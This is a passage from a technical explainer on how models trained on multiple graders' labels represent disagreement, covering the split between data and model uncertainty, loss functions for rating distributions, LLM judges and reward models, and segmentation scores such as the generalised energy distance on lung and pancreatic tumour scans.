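When the label is yes or no, a model that matches the mean label also matches the total spread. If its average probability of yes equals the fraction $p$ of graders who said yes, its total predictive variance is $p(1-p)$, the same as the graders' variance. But matching the mean doesn't determine how that total divides into data uncertainty and model uncertainty, and every possible division can have the same cross-entropy. For numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, it doesn't determine even the total, because ratings with the same average can have very different spreads.

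### Same total, different division

A model may give a different probability of yes, $q$, each time it runs. If the average of $q$ over the runs is $p$, the label is yes with probability $p$ and has variance $p(1-p)$, however much $q$ varies between runs.

The data uncertainty is the average of $q(1-q)$ over the runs. Since the average of $q^2$ equals $p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] = \mathbb{E}[q] - \mathbb{E}[q^2] = p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

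Any variance between runs therefore comes out of the data uncertainty, which can be anything from 0 to $p(1-p)$. Three models with a mean of 0.5, at a pixel where the graders split evenly, cover the range:

| Output $q$ | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty | Total | Cross-entropy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
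| 0 or 1, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

In the middle row, the two parts are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.3² = 0.09. The 0-or-1 model is completely certain on every run, but it predicts 0 on half of its runs and 1 on the other half. The cross-entropy is the same for all three models because it depends only on the average prediction.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, use the term "mean-preserving spread" for this kind of change, which spreads out a model's probabilities without moving their average. They interpret total uncertainty as the expected squared error of someone who predicts the mean, and model uncertainty as how much that error would fall if that person learned the right value of $q$. For the 0.2-or-0.8 model, learning which value is right would cut the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. The model that always outputs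 0.5 allows only one value of $q$, so the error would stay at 0.25.

The division matters most to a developer who wants to use the model's data uncertainty to measure the graders' disagreement. Hu and colleagues define data uncertainty as the variance among the graders' masks, which is 0.25 at this pixel. The 0.2-or-0.8 model's data uncertainty is 0.16, about a third too low, even though its mean is right. When the mean is matched, data uncertainty equals the graders' variance only if $q$ doesn't vary, which leaves no model uncertainty at that pixel.

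### Can training choose the right division?

Cross-entropy can determine the division, depending on whether the developer averages the runs before or after computing the loss. Averaging first, as in the table, gives one loss on the averaged prediction. If the developer instead computes a loss for each run and averages the losses, the always-0.5 model still has a loss of 0.693, but the loss of the 0.2-or-0.8 model rises to 0.916 and that of the 0-or-1 model becomes infinite.

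*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analysed both choices for networks that output a distribution over $q$ in a single run. For yes/no labels this is usually a Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With both parameters at 1, the distribution is flat from 0 to 1 and has a variance of 0.083. With both at 100, it is a narrow peak around 0.5 with a variance of 0.001. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in each case, so a loss on the averaged prediction is the same for both. Such a loss has no unique minimum, and the model uncertainty that training arrives at is arbitrary.

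In one test on synthetic data, the true probability of a yes varied smoothly with one input, and the same small network was trained 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, with only the random starting weights changed. When the loss was computed on the averaged prediction, the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ varied widely between runs. When the losses were averaged instead, both parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, so the distribution kept narrowing towards a single value. Adding a penalty on narrow distributions made the results more stable, but the amount of model uncertainty then depended on the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses.

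The spread narrows because cross-entropy is convex. The loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions, so a model always does at least as well by giving the average every time. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) illustrates this with a coin. After one head in two tosses, the averaged loss is lowest for a model that puts all its weight on 0.5 as the probability of heads. The same model has the lowest averaged loss after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, even though the evidence is far stronger.

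A better loss probably can't make the spread match if each example has only one label. According to *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), there seems to be no meaningful loss on observed labels that is lowest when a model reports its true model uncertainty.

### What a second label adds

Labels from several graders per example carry information that single labels don't about whether uncertainty comes from the example or from the model. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model predicts 50% for each scan in a large group. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half a bone that clearly doesn't, with the model unable to tell which is which.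 With one doctor's label per scan, about half the labels are yes in both cases.

A second, independent label per scan lets us tell the two cases apart. The two doctors disagree on about half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and on none if they are clear-cut. In general, two independent doctors disagree about a scan with probability $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is now the share of all doctors who would say yes to it. The rate of disagreement in the group is therefore twice the average data uncertainty. For example, if $q$ is 0.2 for half the scans and 0.8 for the rest, the rate would be 32%.

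Training on the mean label does not use the disagreement within each pair of labels. In the ambiguous group, the mean of the two labels is 0 for a quarter of the scans, 0.5 for half and 1 for a quarter. In the clear-cut group, it is 0 for half and 1 for half. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so if the model gives every scan in a group the same prediction, its average loss depends only on the average of the mean labels, which is 0.5 in both groups.

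Ahdritz and colleagues propose calibrating the model to pairs of labels. Among scans that get the same prediction, the predicted shares of yes-yes, split and no-no pairs should match the observed shares. They prove that, for a variance-like measure of uncertainty, two labels per scan are enough to separate the uncertainty due to grader disagreement from the model's own uncertainty. Other measures need more labels, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels per scan.

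The labels have to be independent, but each radiologist reading the lung scans saw the other three's marks before finalising their own. Their final labels probably disagree less than those of four independent readers would, so the method would underestimate the data uncertainty and attribute too much of the total uncertainty to the model.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for models that have already been trained. Ordinary calibration groups examples by the model's average prediction and requires that average to match the observed frequency in each group. Hoarau's test has the same requirement but groups examples by the full distribution of $q$. Suppose $q$ is always 0.5 for images in one set, and is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 for each image in another set of the same size, so the average prediction is 0.5 on both. If graders say yes 40% of the time on the first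 set and 60% on the second, they say yes half the time overall, so the model passes the ordinary test but fails Hoarau's on both sets.

All three models in the table pass this test, though, so it can't distinguish between them. An equivalent form of the test requires the variance of $q$ to equal the average squared distance between the separate runs and the observed frequency. If graders say yes half of the time, both quantities are 0 for the always-0.5 model, 0.09 for the 0.2-or-0.8 model, and 0.25 for the 0-or-1 model.

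Some evidence suggests that the choice of model affects how uncertainty is divided in practice. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained classifiers on Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 emotions. One version gave a single answer per comment. The other three averaged many answers from dropout, from five separately trained classifiers, or from 30 sets of weights sampled during training. They checked whether the emotions with the most data uncertainty, measured by entropy, were also the ones people disagreed about most.

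All four versions learned from the annotators' distributions with the same loss, but their rank correlations were 0.21, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.49. The same versions trained on majority labels had higher correlations, from 0.27 to 0.56, so keeping the disagreement in the target did not make data uncertainty a better guide to that disagreement. The test is weak because it covers only 23 emotions, and the 95% interval for the best version trained on distributions ran from 0.10 to 0.78. The versions also differed in how well they matched the annotators' distributions, so some of the gap between them may not come from the division.

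### Training on the variance alone

If a developer cares about the spread, they could train the model to match the graders' variance directly. For a model with one output per pixel, the obvious loss is the squared difference

$$L(q) = \big(q(1-q) - p(1-p)\big)^2.$$

Matching only the variance is a poor substitute for cross-entropy. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, 0.16, so if one grader in five says yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.8 has a loss of zero. It matches the amount of disagreement but predicts the wrong majority.

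The gradient is also a problem. The derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = 2\big(q(1-q) - p(1-p)\big)(1-2q),$$

and the last factor is zero at $q = 0.5$ whatever the graders said. A model that outputs 0.5 where the graders' mean is 0.2 has a positive loss but gets no push in either direction. Using the absolute difference instead of the square doesn't help, since its derivative contains the same factor.

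Away from 0.5, training can move the output in the wrong direction. At $q = 0.6$ the derivative is −0.032, so training raises the output towards 0.8. At $q = 0.4$ it is +0.032, so training lowers the output towards 0.2. Which answer the model learns therefore depends on which side of 0.5 it starts. At $q = 0.6$, the derivative with respect to the logit, the network's raw score, is −0.008. For cross-entropy it is $q - p = 0.4$, which is about 50 times as large and has the right sign.

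Hu and colleagues tried matching the two variances directly, using squared and absolute differences, but reported only that it did "not work well". They switched to matching the means with cross-entropy. They don't explain why matching the variances worked poorly, but the flat gradient may be the reason.

The same ambiguity affects evaluation. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) measure how well a model's variance correlates with the graders' variance over a dataset. A model that gave the graders' probabilities with yes and no swapped would get a perfect score, so they also report the average gap between the model's probability and the graders' mean. But the average gap isn't enough by itself either. In one of their examples, 33% of graders say yes to one text and 40% to another. A model that predicts 40% and 33%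 has a smaller average gap than one that predicts 15% and 40%, but it ranks the wrong text as more disputed.

### Averaging scores loses the spread

The result for yes/no labels also holds with more than two classes if the developer averages one-hot labels, which are rows of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen class. Suppose four people label a photo as cat, cat, dog and bird. Averaging their one-hot labels gives 0.5 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.25 for bird. These are the shares of graders who chose each class, so a model that matches them also matches the total spread, but not necessarily its division into data and model uncertainty.

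Averaging numerical scores is different. Here are four sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Ratings | Average | Variance | Histogram (share giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 5, 1, 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.125, 0, 0.75, 0, 0.125 |

The mean of yes/no labels determines their variance because squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the mean of the squares equals the mean. For ratings from 1 to 5, the mean of the squares generally can't be calculated from the mean rating, so matching the mean doesn't guarantee matching the variance.

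Training on the individual ratings instead of their average doesn't help if the model still outputs one number. The usual loss is the squared error, and for an output $m$ its average over the graders is

$$(m - \text{average rating})^2 + \text{variance of the ratings}.$$

The best output is 3 for every row in the table. The variance affects only the lowest possible loss, which is 0 for the first row and 4 for the second. The model has no output that could represent this difference.

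### Two ways to keep the spread

The more direct remedy is to predict the histogram of ratings. The model outputs a probability for each rating, and training lowers the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the share of graders who chose each rating. The average and variance can both be calculated from the predicted probabilities.

Its main weakness is that a few graders give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would choose each of the five ratings. If 10% of people would give a text a rating of 1, the chance that none of four graders does so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These errors partly cancel over many similar examples, but a large network can also memorise them.

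Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the ratings. Suppose every grader gives a 5, and the model puts 0.7 on 5. Its loss is 0.357 whether it puts the other 0.3 on 4 or on 1. The ranked probability score accounts for order by comparing cumulative probabilities. For each rating below the top, it takes the model's probability of that rating or lower, subtracts the share of graders who gave that rating or lower (here 0), and squares the result. The sum of these squares is 0.09 if the 0.3 is on 4, and 0.36 if it is on 1.

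The alternative is to predict the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ together. Usually this means assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve and minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

averaged over the graders' ratings $y$. The minimum is at the average and variance of the ratings. This takes only two outputs and works for measurements that have no fixed list of values, such as the volume of a tumour.

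The main weakness is the assumed shape of the curve. The last two rows of the table both have an average of 3 and a variance of 1, but in one the graders split into two groups and in the other most of them agree. The fitted curve is the same for both and peaks at 3, a rating that none of the split graders gave. With ratings of 1, 5, 1, 5, the curve puts about a third of its probability below 1 or above 5. When graders are unanimous, the loss falls without limit as $\sigma^2$ approaches zero, so developers need to set a minimum variance.

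### Models that learn the distribution of ratings

Much recent work on rating distributions concerns models that score the outputs of language models, such as reward models, whose scores developers train a language model to increase. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people compared or rated pairs of answers. People disagreed about which answer was better for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. By the researchers' own analysis of samples, over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request, and weren't just mistakes.

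In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. A reward model trained with squared error on the combined ratings scored the two answers in a pair an average of 1.57 points apart when nobody opposed the majority's choice, 0.86 apart when most people called it a tie, and 1.34 apart when some people strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. It scored these contested pairs more like clear wins than ties. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on every person's ratings to predict a distribution of scores. These models were better at identifying contested pairs, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

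The other kind is the LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate answers as a human evaluator would. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on either the most common human label or the full histogram of human labels. Their method also shifts the histograms during training towards the nearby distribution the model fits worst, so that the model doesn't memorise the noise from having few raters. The table gives the KL divergence from the human distribution for the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 (lower is better).

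| Dataset | Most common label | Histogram | Histogram with shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.715 | 0.334 | 0.324 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.742 | 0.271 | 0.243 |
| SummEval (summaries, rated 1–5) | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.525 |
| MT-Bench (which answer is better) | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.675 |

Using the histogram cut the divergence by more than half on the sentence pairs, which had five labels each, but by only 14% on the summaries. It made no difference on MT-Bench, probably because some pairs have only one rating, and the histogram of one rating is the same as the most common label. The gain on MT-Bench came entirely from shifting the targets. Accuracy against the most common label barely changed on any dataset. Chen and colleagues did not compare against a model trained on the most common label and then recalibrated, so some of the improvement probably comes just from removing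 overconfidence.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, did include that comparison. They left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that corrects the judge's internal activations at one layer, using individual human ratings. They tested it on 14 sets of ratings, 11 of them on ordered scales, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the raters'. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.83. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B were:

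| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Unmodified judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature fitted to the raters' distributions | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Correction to the internal activations | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on the raters' distributions | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration, which changes only the output probabilities, achieved 83% of the improvement from fine-tuning. This fits what Bisharat and colleagues found for cyberbullying. The activation correction can provide some of the remaining improvement with far fewer trained parameters than fine-tuning (about 115,000 versus 10.1 million). However, it needs human ratings for each new criterion, and it transferred poorly from one dataset to another.

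Lyu and colleagues also compared loss functions on the ordered scales. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ranked probability score gave an average distance of 0.370, against 0.389 for cross-entropy, and it did better in 39 of 42 comparisons across four judges. The advantage is small, so a developer who already uses cross-entropy on a histogram would gain little by switching.

Learning the distribution also improved the judge's predicted averages. The rank correlation between its expected rating and the raters' average rose from 0.449 to 0.579. The best method designed to match averages reached 0.474 when tested on all 11 ordered scales. So a developer who wants only average scores may still benefit from training on individual ratings.

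The KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon distance both fall when a model gets the average right, so neither isolates the spread. Ni and colleagues measured the spread separately. They asked language models, without training them on ratings, to predict how people would label hate speech, emotions and preferred chatbot answers. In 95% of comparisons, asking a model directly what share of people would say yes gave a better correlation with the human variance than asking it for an answer ten times and counting the results. Counting predicted the majority label better 72% of the time. A model can therefore predict the majority label well but estimate the amount of disagreement poorly.

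A learned spread also depends on who did the rating. SummEval has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers for the same 1,600 summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, which suggests they weren't answering at random, but a panel of three experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. Pooling all eight ratings into one histogram would mix the disagreement within each panel with the difference between the panels. A model trained on that histogram could match its spread without matching the spread of either panel.

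## What does a per-pixel average leave out about whole outlines?

A per-pixel average gives the share of graders who marked each pixel, but not which pixels they marked together. Graders who disagree about whether a nodule exists can produce the same averages as graders who all see a nodule but put it in different places. A model that only matches the averages can therefore draw masks that no grader would draw, and can be badly wrong about how much the marked area varies between graders. The standard score for comparing sets of masks, the generalised energy distance, detects only some of these errors.

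### A 100-pixel nodule

Suppose a possible nodule covers 100 pixels. Two graders mark all of them and two leave the image blank. The mean label is 0.5 at every pixel, so a model trained with cross-entropy learns to output 0.5 at each one.

The graders' areas are 100, 100, 0 and 0 pixels, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. If the model draws each pixel independently, like a coin flip, its masks also have an average area of 50, but the standard deviation is only 5. About 96% of its masks have between 40 and 60 pixels.

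The area is the sum of the pixel labels $y_i$, and the variance of a sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(y_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j).$$

Each of the 100 pixels has a variance of 0.25, so the first sum is 25, which would be the whole variance if pixels were independent. The covariance measures whether two pixels tend to get the same label. The same half of the graders marks both pixels in any pair, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs add 2,475, for a total of 2,500, or 50². A model that treats pixels as independent matches every pixel's variance but misses 99% of the variance of the area.

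Covariance can also make the area less variable. If two graders mark only the left half of the region and two mark only the right half, the mean label is still 0.5 everywhere, but every mask has exactly 50 pixels:

| Masks | Mean label at each pixel | Area | Standard deviation of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full, two blank | 0.5 | 0 or 100 | 50 |
| Two left half, two right half | 0.5 | always 50 | 0 |
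| Independent pixels | 0.5 | about 50 | 5 |

### Speckle, and what thresholding hides

Drawing each pixel's label independently produces an image that looks like static. Suppose 100 pixels form a 10 × 10 square, and each has a 50% chance of being labeled as inside the outline. The square contains 180 pairs of adjacent pixels, and the two labels differ in about 90 of them. Inside a real outline, all the pixels have the same label.

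*Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Le Folgoc and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to two assumptions behind the usual loss. The network computes one fixed score per pixel from the image, and each pixel's label depends only on that pixel's score. The probability of a whole mask is then the product of the pixel probabilities. In the example, this product is $0.5^{100}$ for each grader's mask, which gives a whole-mask loss of 69.3. A model that put half its probability on the full mask and half on the blank one would have a whole-mask loss of 0.69. Per-pixel cross-entropy is the same for both models because their per-pixel averages are the same.

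One test used a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely masks, which differed only in whether the middle seven pixels were all on or all off. A model with independent noise at each pixel learned the right average and the right uncertain pixels, but its samples were speckled. Its log-likelihood was −4.87, close to the −4.85 that seven independent coin flips give. A model that also learned covariances between pixels reached −0.93, and the best possible value is −0.69.

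Most segmentation systems avoid speckle by thresholding, marking every pixel whose probability is above 0.5. This gives one clean mask but hides the disagreement. If three of the four graders had marked the nodule, every pixel in it would have a probability of 0.75 and the system would always output the full mask. When the graders split evenly, the direction of a tiny error in the predicted probability determines whether the system outputs a full mask or a blank one.

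Thresholding the average at many levels recovers some of the disagreement. If the threshold is a random number between 0 and 1, the 100-pixel nodule comes out full half the time and blank half the time, which matches the two graders' masks. This works because one grader's mask contains the other's. It fails for the graders who marked the left and right halves, because the result is again a full or blank mask, and they drew neither.

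### When the average is enough

The per-pixel average is enough to make an uncertainty map, which shows how much graders disagree at each pixel. It is also enough to calculate the average volume. Popordanoska, Bertels and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation*, proved that if a model's probabilities are calibrated within an image, adding them up gives the correct expected volume. In the example, the sum is 50 pixels, which is the correct average even though no grader drew a nodule of that size.

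The per-pixel average may also be enough when graders differ only by small drawing errors. *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen, 2024) studied prostate images that six people had outlined almost identically. An ordinary network's pixel probabilities reproduced the uncertainty along the edge at least as well as models that sample whole masks.

Other uses depend on how pixels vary together:

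- **Range of volumes.** A doctor who wants to know how large or small the nodule might be needs the covariances.
- **Presence of a lesion.** Independent draws nearly always contain some marked pixels. Even if only one grader in 20 marks the 100-pixel nodule, the chance that an independent draw has at least one marked pixel is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.
- **Contact with a vessel.** Suppose ten tumour pixels would touch a blood vessel, and half of the graders mark all ten while the other half mark none. The chance of contact is 50%, but independent draws give 99.9%.

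Ratios have the same problem. *Uncertainty Propagation for Echocardiography Clinical Metric Estimation via Contour Sampling*, a 2025 paper on heart ultrasound, calculates area, volume and ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) from each sampled outline. A probability map can't give the range of any of these without an assumption about which pixels vary together.

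### The generalised energy distance

Researchers who build models that sample whole masks need a score that compares a set of samples with a set of graders' masks. In 2018, Kohl and colleagues adopted the generalised energy distance (GED) for this. For two masks, let $d$ be one minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both masks mark divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Two identical masks have a distance of 0, and two masks with no overlap have a distance of 1. Two blank masks also count as identical. Let $\bar d_{MG}$ be the average distance between a mask from the model and a mask from a grader, $\bar d_{MM}$ the average between two masks from the model, and $\bar d_{GG}$ the average between two graders' masks. The squared distance, which papers usually just call the GED, is

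$$D^2 = 2\bar d_{MG} - \bar d_{MM} - \bar d_{GG}.$$

The score rises with the distance between the model's masks and the graders', and falls as the masks within each set become more varied. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

In the 100-pixel example, the distance between a full mask and a blank one is 1, and two graders drawn with replacement differ half the time, so the last term is 0.5. A speckled mask is at an average distance of 0.5 from the full mask and 1 from the blank one, for an overall average of 0.75. Two speckled masks share about a third of the pixels that either marks, so their distance is about 0.67.

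| Model | Distance to graders | Variety among its masks | GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or blank, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent speckle | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always the full mask | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The speckle scores better than the full mask, although two of the four graders drew exactly the full mask and none would draw the speckle. It is further from the graders' masks, but it gains more from its variety than it loses from that distance. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2019) noted this weakness in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities*, writing that the score "unduly rewards sample diversity" when samples match the graders poorly.

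A lower GED doesn't necessarily mean more varied masks, although *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization*, a 2025 paper, describes it that way. If all four graders draw the same outline, a model that always draws that outline gets a perfect score of zero even though its masks don't vary.

The score also depends on the number of samples. The 2018 formula compares each sampled mask with every sample, including itself, which gives a distance of zero. With few samples, this makes the variety look too small. In the 100-pixel example, even a perfect model scores 0.5 divided by the number of samples, or about 0.03 with 16 samples and 0.005 with 100.

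On the lung scans, the 2018 model's average GED fell from 0.811 with one sample to 0.388 with four, 0.321 with eight and 0.287 with 16. Kohl and colleagues read this as a sign of better matching, but the formula 0.25 + 0.56/n, for n samples, reproduces all four figures to within 0.002, so nearly all of the fall probably comes from the self-comparisons. A GED from 100 samples is not comparable with one from 16.

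The choice of test scans also affects the score. Kassapis, Dikov and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Adversarial Refinement for Stochastic Semantic Segmentation*, got 0.243 for their model on the original split of the lung scans and 0.228 on a random split. That 0.015 gap is larger than the difference between some of the models in their comparison, two of which scored 0.224 and 0.225.

### Whether there is a lesion counts most

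The distance between a blank mask and a non-blank one is always 1, however small the marked area. Suppose half the experts outline a nodule and half leave the image blank. A model that draws the full nodule half the time and marks one stray pixel the other half has a GED of 0.5, as bad as a model that always draws the full nodule. A model that leaves the image blank half the time and otherwise draws only half of the nodule gets a better score of 0.25, even though its outlines are far too small.

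This matters on the lung scans because blank masks are common. All four radiologists marked the lesion in only 638 of the 1,992 test images that Kohl and colleagues used. Monteiro and colleagues counted an average of 1.6 blank masks out of four per image.

Zepf and colleagues therefore split the GED into two more specific scores. One uses a distance of 0 if both masks are blank or neither is, and 1 otherwise, so it measures only whether the model reproduces the disagreement about presence. The other keeps the usual distance but ignores blank masks, so it measures only outlines. In the example, they give:

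| Model | GED | Presence only | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or blank, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the nodule or blank | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent speckle | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Always the full mask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full mask or one stray pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

They tested several models on 1,980 images from the lung scans, including the 2018 model of Kohl and colleagues and that of Monteiro and colleagues. A different model did best on each of the three scores, and the ranking by GED mostly followed the presence score. A developer who chooses a model by GED alone could therefore pick one with worse outlines without noticing. These models are now old, but the problem comes from the distance itself, so it should affect newer models too.

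### Hungarian-matched IoU

In their 2019 paper, Kohl and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't reward variety in itself. Hungarian-matched IoU pairs each sampled mask with one grader's mask so that the total IoU is as high as possible, then averages the IoU over the pairs. A higher score is better. With 16 samples and four graders, each grader's mask is used four times. A pair of blank masks has an IoU of 1.

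In the example, always drawing the full mask scores 0.5, because half of the pairs match perfectly and half don't match at all. Speckle scores about 0.27, so this score ranks the two correctly. But it still depends heavily on presence. The model with the stray pixel also scores 0.5, while the model that draws only half of the nodule scores 0.75.

Kohl and colleagues' results show how disagreement about whether a lesion is present affects the scores. Their 2019 model scored 0.53 on all the lung test images, and a re-implementation of their 2018 model scored 0.50. On the 638 images where all four radiologists marked a lesion, the scores were 0.47 and 0.37. The gap between the models was about three times as large on these images, where the radiologists could disagree only about the outline.

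Hungarian-matched IoU can also fail to separate a model that samples varied masks from one that doesn't. Kassapis and colleagues trained a version of their model that drew almost the same mask every time. Its Hungarian-matched IoU was 0.477, close to the 0.500 of Kohl and colleagues' 2018 model, but the two models' GEDs were 0.639 and 0.320, respectively. The metrics miss different problems, so reporting both is better than reporting one.

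### A score for volume

The ranked probability score has a continuous version, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which suits volumes. It compares a cumulative distribution $F$ with a single number $V$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(v) - \mathbb{1}[v \ge V]\big)^2\,dv.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[v \ge V]$ is 1 when the volume $v$ is at least $V$ and 0 otherwise. Normally $F$ is the model's forecast and $V$ is what actually happened, but CURVAS-PDACVI, the pancreatic tumour competition that supplied TwinTrack's test scans, reverses these roles. According to its *Metrics & evaluation* page, $F$ is a bell curve fitted to the five experts' volumes and $V$ is the sum of the model's voxel probabilities.

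This means the score tests only whether the model's average volume is right. In the 100-pixel example, the bell curve has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Independent speckle and the correct mixture of full and blank masks both have probabilities that add up to 50, so both score 11.7, the best possible. Always drawing the full mask scores 30.1. If the model's distribution were the forecast and each grader's area were the outcome, the average scores would be 25 for the correct mixture, 47 for speckle and 50 for the full mask, so a model would score better for getting the spread right.

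*Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge results*, a 2025 paper on an earlier competition with the same volume score, describes the score as accounting for the prediction's spread as well as its centre. The score can't account for spread, because the prediction is a single number. The small improvement in TwinTrack's volume score after adjustment is therefore not evidence about the spread of its volumes.

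### What recent benchmarks measure

GED is still the usual score on the lung scans, often alongside Hungarian-matched IoU. *KANResDiff* (2026) uses 100 samples for the GED and 32 for the matched IoU. *SARFA* (2026) generates 16 masks per image and reports both scores. Neither paper separates presence from outlines, which Zepf and colleagues suggest doing.

Both also report a "maximum" score for Dice, an overlap measure similar to IoU. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (2026) computes its version by matching each grader's mask to the closest sampled mask and averaging the scores. This measures whether the samples include every grader's opinion, but not whether each opinion appears at the right frequency. In the example, a model that drew 15 blank masks and one full one would get a perfect score if two blank masks count as a match.

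The same paper reports the mean Dice over all pairs of samples and graders, which favours a model that always predicts the majority's label. If three of four graders mark the nodule, a model that always draws it averages 0.75, while one that draws it in three-quarters of its samples, matching the graders, averages 0.625.

Other papers add per-pixel scores. *PCA-Enhanced Probabilistic U-Net for Effective Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports likelihood, Brier score and calibration error alongside the GED. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) reports calibration separately for each of the four lung-scan graders and concludes that the fourth is the hardest to predict. But the lung-scan files list the radiologists in no consistent order, so "the fourth grader" isn't the same person in every scan.

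CURVAS-PDACVI uses none of these scores for sampled masks. Each team submits one mask and one probability map per scan, so the scoring doesn't directly reward a model for predicting which voxels go together. To score contact with blood vessels, the organisers threshold the probability map at six levels and compare the resulting range of contact with the experts' range. As before, each mask contains every mask made at a higher threshold, so the method can represent experts who draw larger or smaller versions of a tumour, but not experts who put it in different places.

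*Assessing Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Vascular Invasion* (Riera-Marín, Sikha and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition's results. Of six systems, BreizhSeg had the best overlap and calibration. TwinTrack was closest to the experts on four of the five blood vessels, and CorpuSeg was closest on the other. ROISeg had the best volume score, although its developers merged the five experts' masks into one consensus before training and did not model uncertainty. This is less surprising because the volume score checks only the average.

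The organisers also left out 16 of the 125 scans they had selected, because at least one radiologist found no tumour to outline. The benchmark therefore doesn't test disagreement about whether a tumour is present, which is the kind of disagreement that most affects scores for the lung scans.

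## How did the first method train predicted uncertainty on grader disagreement, and what did it show?

Hu and colleagues (2019) took a model that samples whole masks and added a loss that pulls its average prediction at each pixel towards the graders' mean label. On lung scans, the new model matched the graders' masks better than two existing models did. On prostate scans, it beat only the weaker of the two. Its map of data uncertainty also correlated better with the graders' disagreement than a standard method's map did. But the experiments don't show that the uncertainty is calibrated, or that the new loss caused the improvement. The loss controls only the total variance, and by the paper's formula, model uncertainty could make up nearly all of it.

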